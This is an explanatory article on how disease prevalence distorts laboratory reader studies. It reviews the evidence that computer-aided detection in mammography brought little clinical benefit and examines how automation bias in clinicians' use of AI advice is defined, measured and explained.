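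Evans and colleagues cite this reanalysis as consistent with a shift in threshold, but readers were more confident that disease was present when it was rarer. If they had reported every case above a fixed rating, they would have missed fewer nodules at low prevalence, the reverse of what happened in routine screening. One possible explanation is that readers broadened their idea of what counts as disease. Lyu and colleagues describe several experiments without feedback in which people broadened their idea of a target as it became rare, for instance by calling more purplish dots blue. Rating a case also differs from deciding what to do about it. A radiologist might rate a faint shadow slightly higher because there is little else of interest in the set, and still want more evidence before acting on it.

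A later experiment by FDA researchers and colleagues recorded both. Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, took mammograms of women with dense breasts from a large clinical trial and put together sets with different shares of cancer. Twenty radiologists read each set. For every case they first decided whether to recall the woman and then gave a score. The investigators had described the prevalence to them beforehand. These are the results for digital mammograms, with those of the original trial for comparison:

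| Setting | Prevalence | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 0.8% | 0.78 | 57% | 91% |
| Laboratory | 10.6% | 0.70 | 68% | 61% |
| Laboratory | 26.6% | 0.72 | 72% | 59% |
| Laboratory | 45.6% | 0.71 | 75% | 53% |

Across the three laboratory sets, the AUC stayed almost the same while readers recalled more women with cancer and more without. The pattern was the same for film mammograms. Gallas and colleagues call the trend moderate and did not test it in a combined statistical model. They note that it is consistent with a decision-maker weighing the risks and benefits of recall. Readers changed their recall decisions much less than the theoretical optimum in the first table would require.

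The difference between the laboratory and the trial is much larger. The laboratory readers' threshold *c* fell from −0.09 at 10.6% prevalence to −0.30 at 45.6%, but in the trial *c* was 0.58. In the theory, the best threshold changes in proportion to the logarithm of the odds of disease. If the laboratory trend continued at that rate down to 0.8% prevalence, *c* would be only about 0.2. This crude extrapolation suggests that prevalence explains less than half of the gap. Other differences could explain the rest, since the laboratory readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, viewed differently processed images and knew that no patient's care depended on their answers.

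There is also some evidence that thresholds move in ordinary care. Willis (2012) studied junior doctors interpreting X-rays in a clinical setting and found that their sensitivity and specificity could change with prevalence. Willis's preferred explanation is that the doctors adjusted their threshold based on earlier results. The AUC can also change with prevalence. Gallas and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs had significantly different AUCs at 20% and 60% prevalence. Still, a developer who reports only the AUC from a reader study will usually miss a prevalence effect, even one large enough to change how many cancers readers find.

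### What an AI's flag means when cancer is rare

An AI's positive predictive value falls as a disease becomes rarer, so a reader should also draw different conclusions from its flags in a study and at work. For example, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be used on 10,000 women in a test set where half have cancer, and on 10,000 in a screening programme where 5 in 1,000 do.

| | Test set | Screening |
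|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged | 4,500 | 45 |
| Healthy women flagged | 500 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are cancers | 90% | 4.3% |
| Share of unflagged women who have cancer | 10% | 0.06% |

In both settings, a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by nine. The odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1 in the test set and from 1:199 to 9:199 in screening.

A reader can therefore be right to act on a flag in the study and dismiss an identical one in the clinic. Suppose again that a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, so that recall is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above about 1%. The flagged spot looks harmless to the reader, and that appearance is ten times as common in healthy women as in women with cancer. If the reader's impression and the AI's flag are independent evidence, the chance of cancer is 47% in the test set and 0.45% in screening, so the reader should recall only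 the woman in the test set. An investigator who saw only these two decisions might wrongly conclude that the reader had stopped paying attention to the AI in the clinic.

Cancer is also much rarer among unflagged women in screening than in the test set, at about 1 in 1,800 compared with 1 in 10. A reader who skips unflagged images in the test set will soon miss cancers, but in screening, a reader could stop checking them for weeks without missing one.

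The problem remains when an AI gives a probability instead of a flag. *Prevalence scaling* notes that a computer's estimate can reflect the prevalence of disease in its training data. If half of the training cases had cancer and the developer has not adjusted the estimate, a displayed probability of 90% corresponds to about 4.3% in this screening programme.

Readers may not make these corrections well. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a study in which practitioners often overestimated the chance of disease after seeing a test result. Some radiologists may therefore trust a flag in screening too much, while others may see so many false alarms that they start to dismiss correct flags too.

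These responses also affect how well an enriched study predicts the AI's benefit. The miss rates from Evans and colleagues illustrate this, although their radiologists already had CAD marks on the images. If an AI led readers to catch 40% of the cancers they would otherwise miss, it would add 4.8 percentage points of sensitivity in the laboratory and 12 in the clinic, so the study would understate the benefit. At these miss rates, the prevalence effect could make the AI less helpful in the clinic than in the study only if readers there discounted its correct flags so heavily that they caught fewer than 16% of the cancers they would otherwise miss.

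## Computer-aided detection in mammography: good tests, little clinical benefit

CAD for mammography went on sale in the United States in 1998. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. CAD is the main historical example of diagnostic software that did well in tests and brought little benefit in the clinic. The evidence is detailed enough to compare the laboratory effect and automation bias with simpler explanations, such as radiologists ignoring the software's marks.

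### Read first, then look at the marks

The first product was ImageChecker, from the Californian company R2 Technology. It scanned each film with a laser, searched the digital copy for patterns associated with cancer, and displayed the images on a monitor with suspicious areas marked. It did not assess whether a marked area was malignant. It placed an average of about two marks on each woman's images, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) note in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Since few women in screening have cancer, nearly all the marks were false.

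Radiologists were supposed to read the films as usual, then turn on the CAD marks and re-examine the marked areas on the original films. According to the FDA (1998), radiologists were missing about 20 of every 100 cancers. In half of those cases they had overlooked the signs, and in the other half the signs looked benign. CAD could help mainly with the overlooked cancers.

If readers follow this procedure, CAD should only add findings, because they have already finished an unaided reading when the marks appear. The manufacturer stated in its labelling that proper use did not increase the potential for missed lesions. But readers may search less thoroughly the first time because they know the marks are coming, and they may doubt a correct finding that CAD does not mark.

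### The early evidence

Much of the early evidence measured whether the software could mark cancers, without testing how readers used the marks. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, started with 1,083 mammograms on which radiologists had detected cancer and obtained the previous mammogram for 427 of them. Panels of radiologists reviewed the earlier images without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 had warranted recall. The ImageChecker software correctly marked 89 of these 115 missed cancers, or 77%.

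Burhenne concluded that CAD could have reduced the radiologists' misses by 77%. That would require a reader to act on every correct mark and dismiss the false ones. The study also checked false alarms by comparing recall rates. Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed CAD and 7.6% afterwards, but the study didn't measure whether they found more cancers. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) used a similar method on 377 earlier mammograms and estimated a 21.2% gain in sensitivity, again assuming that readers would act on the correct marks.

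When the FDA approved ImageChecker, it said that the device raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 in every 100 to almost 88. The agency did not explain the calculation. It may have assumed that radiologists would find 77% of the ten cancers in every 100 that they had been overlooking, which would produce that figure.

The best early evidence came from the routine screening of 12,860 women at a breast centre in Plano, Texas, where Timothy Freer and M. J. Ulissey tested ImageChecker. One of two experienced radiologists read each mammogram alone and then immediately re-examined the areas that CAD had marked. The radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and 8 more after seeing the marks, a gain of 20%, according to Oncology News International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*. All eight were at an early stage. The recall rate rose from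 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

Eight cancers are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance alone, the true gain could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. The sequential design is a bigger problem, because any drop in effort during the first reading would have counted as a benefit of CAD. CAD also failed to mark 9 of the 49 cancers. The radiologists found those nine themselves, but if they had relied entirely on the marks, they would have missed all nine, which is more than the eight that CAD added.

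### Results in routine screening

The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice appeared in 2007. A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, found that CAD did not improve diagnostic accuracy at the sites that used it, according to *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, an AuntMinnie article about a rival study. The team examined 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker during that time.

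*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) studied 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women. The images came from 66 facilities, where 271 radiologists read them between 2003 and 2009. The first two columns of results below show Fenton's seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD, and the last two show readings without and with CAD in the 2015 study.

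| | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

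At the seven facilities, biopsies rose by about 20% and specificity fell (both P < .001), while the increase in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance (P = .32). Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could not have reliably detected a modest gain in sensitivity. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional cancer found with CAD, radiologists recalled about 157 more women and 15 more had a biopsy. In Plano, radiologists recalled 19 more women for each additional cancer.

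CAD may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. At the seven facilities, the share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37%. Lehman and colleagues also found more DCIS with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 women versus 0.9, but no more invasive cancer. This is probably because CAD was good at marking calcifications, small calcium deposits that often accompany DCIS. Since many cases of DCIS progress slowly or not at all, finding more of them may prevent fewer deaths than finding the same number of invasive cancers.

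Many radiologists rejected the 2007 findings, though prominent critics also worried that colleagues were misusing CAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The results were similar when Fenton's team left out each facility's first three months with CAD, when radiologists might still have been learning how to use the marks. Lehman and colleagues likewise found no difference after leaving out each radiologist's first year.

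Other studies disagreed about whether CAD improved sensitivity. Matthew Gromet's study of 231,221 mammograms concluded that CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. It compared readings from different periods, so other changes in the practice could have contributed. But Radiology Today reports that a 2011 study of 1.6 million film mammograms found lower specificity with CAD and no better detection. A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which Lehman and colleagues cite, also found more recalls and no significant gain in cancers detected.

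The most worrying result in the 2015 study concerns 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves rules out the possibility that the radiologists working without CAD were simply better. But these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those as in all the study's mammograms read without CAD, they included about 226 cancers, and the difference in sensitivity amounts to about 14 of them. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

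### Cancers that CAD did not mark

Automation bias should do the most harm when CAD fails to mark a cancer and the reader relies on the absence of a mark. Alberdi and colleagues tested this by following up a British laboratory trial in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 cases with and without ImageChecker. In that trial, CAD had not significantly changed the readers' sensitivity or specificity on average, but the cases included few cancers that the software had missed.

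For the follow-up, the investigators assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked the cancer correctly in only 10 of those 30, marked the wrong place in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial, who knew CAD as a fairly sensitive system, read the cases with it. When they missed far more cancers than expected, the investigators asked 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without CAD, to check whether the cases were just difficult.

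| Share of readings in which readers recalled the woman | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy women | 10% | 14% |

The cases were difficult, and experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers with CAD still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers (33%) than readers without it (54%). Most readers with CAD seemed not to realise how badly it was performing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought its marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting.

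Readers weren't randomly assigned to use CAD, so this is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, so they may have been stricter about recalling anyone. According to the signal detection formulas, readers as able as the unaided group who recalled only 10% of healthy women would have found about 61% of the cancers. A stricter threshold could therefore explain about half of the fall from 68% to 52%.

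CAD may itself have made the readers stricter about recalling women. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the original trial, in which the same readers worked with and without CAD, and found that readers who were unsure about a healthy woman tended to move closer to clearing her when they had CAD. The investigators suggest that when CAD fails to mark a cancer, a reader might miss it by ending the search too early, or might notice it but decide that it must be harmless because CAD did not mark it. In the second case, the reader is using CAD to diagnose, which it was not designed to do.

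Taplin and colleagues found similar evidence in another large reader study. Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists in that study were significantly less likely to call a visible lesion without calcifications abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

### Readers who gained and readers who lost

The British trial's average result may also have hidden opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed its 60 cancers in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. They then modelled how the chance of recalling a cancer changed with CAD at different combinations of difficulty and ability.

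For the 44 less able readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most able readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). CAD had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, where readers most needed help. Skilled readers, who could find more of these difficult cancers unaided, could therefore lose the most sensitivity by taking the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

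The loss among skilled readers is less certain than the interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results. They also selected the six best readers partly by their performance without CAD, then measured the decline from that same performance, so regression to the mean could explain part of the loss.

The investigators doubt this had much influence, because ability and unaided sensitivity were not significantly correlated (P = .08), but a result this close to significance doesn't rule it out. Without CAD, the six readers found 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with about 31% for all 50 readers. If that difference was entirely due to luck, regression to the mean would account for roughly 10 of the 14.5 points.

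### Which explanation fits which result

False marks are the simplest explanation for the extra recalls after 1998. A reader who checks two marks on every case will start to find some harmless areas suspicious. The results from Fenton's seven facilities imply that *d′*, which measures how well readers tell cancer from healthy tissue, was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it. On these unadjusted figures, radiologists became more willing to recall women without getting better at identifying which ones had cancer.

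The same thing happened in a laboratory. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports on 19 radiologists who read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but their recall rate among women without cancer also rose, from 17% to 24%. These figures imply a *d′* of 0.49 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The rise in sensitivity looks like a substantial benefit by itself, but the radiologists could have achieved nearly the same result without CAD by recalling more women.

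In the 2003–2009 data, radiologists no longer recalled more women with CAD than without it. They may have learned to dismiss most marks, which would remove the extra false alarms and much of the benefit. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even under the most optimistic assumptions, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one additional cancer. Roughly one mark in eight would have been correct in the British trial, where a third of the cases had cancer, but at the same rate of marking only about one in 450 would be correct in screening.

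Readers ignored correct marks even in tests. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found in *Clinically missed cancer* that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the correct marks. Diagnostic Imaging had earlier reported on the same work that sensitivity rose only from 58% to 64% with CAD, and that Robert Nishikawa said radiologists would miss fewer cancers if they followed its correct advice more often. In a British screening trial that included 201 women with cancer, readers did not recall 16 whose cancers CAD had correctly marked, according to AuntMinnie.

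Ignored marks can explain most of the missing benefit under the earlier model, gain = *p* × (1 − *s*), where *p* is the share of otherwise missed cancers that readers catch because of the marks. The value of *p* is 0.77 for Burhenne's potential benefit and 0.40 for the FDA's figures, but only 0.14 for the rise from 58% to 64%. For the radiologists in the 2015 study, whose unaided sensitivity was 87.3%, a *p* of 0.14 would produce a gain of 1.8 percentage points.

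They cannot explain a loss of sensitivity, and sensitivity in the 2015 study was 2 points lower with CAD, although the confidence interval also allows a gain of about 1 point. If the loss is real and *p* was 0.14, then out of every 100 cancers, readers using CAD must have missed about 3.8 of those they would have found unaided, or about one in 23. A fairly small amount of automation bias would therefore be enough to cancel CAD's benefit and cause some harm.

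But the women and the facilities also differed. Asian or Pacific Islander women made up 34% of the group whose mammograms were read without CAD and 7% of the group with CAD. About 58% of the women in the group without CAD had been screened a year earlier, compared with 73% in the group with CAD. The interval matters because a cancer that has had only one year to grow is usually harder to see. In Fenton's data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened about a year after their last mammogram and 88% for those screened after about two years.

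Lehman and colleagues adjusted for both of these differences, but their comparison of the same 107 radiologists with and without CAD did not adjust for breast density or the year of the mammogram. Radiologists might also have used CAD more often for difficult cases. Neither of the two large studies recorded which cancers CAD had marked or whether radiologists had finished reading before they looked at the marks. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether a radiologist missed a cancer because CAD had not marked it or would have missed it anyway.

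*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the largest randomised trial of CAD, with 31,057 women in Britain. Two readers normally check each mammogram there, so the trial compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. The single reader with CAD found almost the same number of cancers as the two readers, but the trial had no group with one unaided reader, so it could not show how much CAD helped.

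The laboratory effect explains only part of this history. Freer and Ulissey obtained their favourable result in a working clinic, with the usual prevalence of cancer. The British laboratory trial found no significant benefit, and a later reader study of digital mammograms found no effect of CAD on radiologists' interpretations. Both laboratory results roughly matched those of Fenton's and Lehman's studies of clinical practice. The failed predictions came mostly from counting the missed cancers that CAD could mark and assuming that readers would act on the marks.

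### Payment for CAD and the review of newer AI

In 2001, three years after CAD was approved, radiologists used it to read fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and use rose quickly. By 2012, 83% of the screening mammograms in the research network that supplied Lehman's data were digital images read with CAD. Most of this growth came before any large study had shown a clinical benefit, and use continued to rise after the 2007 study.

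According to Lehman and colleagues, Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. They questioned why insurers should pay for a technology with no established benefit. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) reports that Fenton, in a commentary published with their study, called for an end to Medicare coverage. By 2018, Medicare had stopped paying extra for CAD and included it in the general payment for a mammogram.

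By then, developers were replacing CAD with AI that learned to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms. In *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (*BMJ*, 2021), Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this newer software. They found 12 studies, covering 131,822 women, and judged the studies' methods to be poor. None of the studies had measured the AI's accuracy prospectively in screening practice.

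The results depended heavily on where the radiologists had read the mammograms. In three large studies, investigators compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in the clinic, and 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. In five small studies, they compared AI with radiologists reading test sets in a laboratory, and all five systems were more accurate than a single radiologist.

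If readers perform worse in the laboratory than in the clinic, that would produce this contrast, but the two groups of studies also used different software and cases. The comparisons with clinical decisions were themselves biased in the radiologists' favour. If the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, she usually had no biopsy, so any cancer she had would count as a false alarm unless doctors diagnosed it soon afterwards. Only a prospective study that follows up the AI's findings can correct this bias, and large randomised trials such as Sweden's MASAI had not yet reported results.

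## What automation bias is and how it is measured

The CAD studies could rarely show whether a radiologist missed a cancer because the software had not marked it. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits faced a similar question in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the pilot's checks. The term automation bias comes from their work. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of highly computerised aircraft to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for errors people make by letting an automated cue replace their own search for evidence.

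A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice. For example, a computer might misread an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. A doctor who accepts the reading might prescribe a blood thinner that the patient doesn't need. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%.

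An omission error means missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor who depends on prescribing software to warn of dangerous drug combinations might prescribe one if the software fails to flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues used simulated prescribing to test for omission errors and for commission errors, which means following wrong advice from the system. Faulty software increased omission errors by 25% to 33%, depending on the task, compared with no software. Participants made commission errors 52% to 66% of the time.

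An aid can cause such errors and still improve performance overall. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

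| | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is inferred from the other results. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about 6 where it failed. The unaided group's results show that the six events the aid did not flag were not simply hard to notice.

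### Other explanations for agreeing with a wrong AI

If an AI gives a low score to a mammogram that contains a cancer and the radiologist then clears the woman, automation bias may be the cause, but the radiologist might also have missed the cancer without the AI. In the British follow-up experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers without CAD also missed many of the cancers that CAD had not marked. Even if CAD caused the whole difference between the two groups, about two-thirds of the misses by readers with CAD would have happened without it.

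The radiologist may also have become complacent, which means checking a system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes complacency as occurring when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency is a failure to monitor the system, whereas automation bias affects the decision itself. The two are hard to tell apart when someone misses something the system did not flag, so *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) treats commission errors as clearer evidence of automation bias.

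Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one receives, whatever its source. A note of "normal" from a colleague would have influenced an anchored radiologist in the same way. An investigator could separate anchoring from automation bias by telling some radiologists that the AI's advice came from a colleague.

A radiologist who has used AI for years may instead have lost skill, as may have happened to doctors who perform colonoscopies. Lost skill would still be a problem with the software switched off, whereas automation bias occurs only when the radiologist receives or expects advice.

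Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and neglect good advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it less useful questions than the investigators did, so some of the gap may come from good advice they never saw rather than advice they rejected.

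### What a measurement needs

To tell whether advice changed a decision, an investigator needs to know the correct diagnosis and record the reader's first answer, the advice and the final answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Possible automation bias |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No evidence that the advice caused the error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Reader resisted wrong advice |
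| Wrong | Right | Right | Advice probably helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Reader did not use good advice |

Investigators have to count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, because counting only the harmful changes would make almost any system look harmful. Goddard reports that in a 1999 study of diagnostic software, doctors moved from a wrong to a right diagnosis in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%, a net gain of 6 percentage points. In three similar studies of decision support, clinicians changed right answers to wrong ones in 7%, 8% and 11% of cases.

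These rates look low partly because they are shares of all cases, including those the clinician got wrong at first. In the study with the 7% rate, only 29% of the first answers were correct, so clinicians abandoned about a quarter of their correct answers. In the study with the 11% rate, physicians chose their own electronic sources, and some may have misread accurate information. Without a record of what they read, we can't tell these mistakes from automation bias.

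Readers also change their answers without any advice, as the Australian mammography readers did when they repeated a test under identical conditions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to repeat the task with AI two weeks later. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

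For numerical answers like these, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the expert, not whether it did harm. Moving to 50% halves the error if the true figure is 60%, but makes a correct estimate wrong if the true figure is 40%. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

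Asking clinicians for a first answer can hide some omission errors, because they have to search the image before seeing any marks. If clinicians normally see the marks from the start, investigators can instead randomly assign who sees them and compare error rates on the same cases. This comparison shows how many extra errors the marks cause, but not which individual decisions they changed.

Such a comparison should include what the clinician does next as well as how they interpret the image or tracing. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave the same ECG to 105 residents (doctors in training), 56 of whom also received a wrong computer reading. The wrong reading did not affect how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who received it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood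 flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

### The 26% figure and the two main reviews

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in a review also called *Automation bias*, examined 74 studies from health care, aviation and other fields. Researchers often cite the review for a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when people receive wrong advice. The calculation is in Goddard's thesis and combines four experiments comparing people who received wrong computer output with people who did not.

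| Experiment | Wrong decisions with wrong output | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs with case descriptions (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| ECGs read by 30 physicians (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Drug infusion orders checked by nurses (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| One ECG read by residents (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
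| Combined | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The 26% is a relative increase. Wrong output raised the rate of wrong decisions from 42% to 54%, or about 12 more per 100 decisions. The figure covers only cases where the output was wrong, so it excludes any benefit from correct advice.

There is little evidence behind the combined risk ratio. The 2009 row is Southern and Arnsten's trial, which had 56 residents in one group and 49 in the other, half the numbers used in the calculation. The analysis seems to have counted each resident twice, once for interpreting the ECG and once for recommending treatment. Leaving the trial out lowers the combined risk ratio only slightly, to about 1.23. The 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44 is probably too narrow, because physicians who read several ECGs contributed several decisions each. The nurses were looking for errors in computer-generated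 orders rather than handwritten ones, so their experiment barely tested diagnostic advice. None of the four experiments involved medical images.

Rosbach and colleagues attribute the 26% to a later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017). Its main finding was that the bias also occurs when people are doing a single task, usually a diagnostic one in which the advice is hard to check. Earlier researchers had mostly linked the bias to people doing several things at once. The review also found that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

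Advice about medical images is hard to check. Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge, but a radiologist checking that a mammogram is normal has to search the whole image. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. In screening, that is the advice clinicians receive most often.

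### Why people follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that accepting advice takes less effort than checking it. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with how mentally demanding a decision is. But in the prescribing experiment, neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected it. Skitka's students did not find the work easier with the aid, and they were no better at keeping their symbol on the target. They may have saved effort by checking the gauges less, but they did not seem to notice the saving or use that effort elsewhere.

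*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of difficult eye cases in which clinicians felt more confident and less burdened when they used a conversational AI, including when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A clinician's sense that the AI is helping is therefore poor evidence that it actually helps.

Marks and alerts may also draw attention away from other evidence. Goddard cites an experiment in which people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was displayed prominently. The display may have distracted them from other evidence, but it may also have made the advice seem more important. Recording where readers look would help distinguish between these explanations.

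The evidence for perceived authority is stronger, though people don't need to think a machine is infallible to follow it. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors (correlation 0.59). On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94%. They still followed about four of the six wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

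Some people may feel that the machine has taken on some of their responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors (correlation 0.66), but they answered the question afterwards and may have been describing what they had just done. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not affect the errors. Goddard cites two studies in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias and one in which it did not. In that last study, people who already felt accountable made fewer errors, so a person's own sense of responsibility may matter more than being told they are accountable.

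The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time experts had for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts did not change right estimates to wrong ones more often, but when they did, the new estimates were further from the truth. They also gave the AI's advice more weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

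### When deferring to an AI is reasonable

If an AI is more accurate than a clinician, deferring to it may be sensible. Whether this counts as automation bias depends on the definition. Under the definition from aviation, a clinician who follows advice instead of checking the evidence shows the bias even when the advice is right. Goddard and colleagues define it as over-reliance on the system, which implies that the clinician would have done better relying on it less.

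Suppose a clinician and an AI each make a yes-or-no diagnosis in the same 1,000 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 760 | 40 |
| Clinician wrong | 140 | 60 |

Alone, the clinician makes 200 errors. By always deferring to the AI, the clinician makes 100, correcting 140 errors but losing 40 cases that they would have diagnosed correctly. In general,

change in accuracy = share of cases only the AI gets right − share only the clinician gets right.

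The net gain in accuracy from always deferring to the AI equals the AI's accuracy minus the clinician's, so deferring reduces total errors only if the AI is more accurate on those cases. It still gets wrong every case that only the clinician would have got right, so patients in those 40 cases are worse off even though the policy halves the number of errors.

Reducing the number of errors can still hurt patients, because some errors do more harm than others. If deferring to an AI prevents 20 false alarms but causes one more missed cancer, there are 19 fewer errors. But if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier screening example, deferring does more harm than good.

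The AI also has to be more accurate on cases like the one the clinician is looking at. Because of hidden stratification, an AI that is more accurate on average may still be less accurate than the clinician on one kind of tumour. A clinician who knows this has good reason to defer to the AI on most images but not on images of that tumour. Without that knowledge, the clinician may have no reliable way to identify the exceptions.

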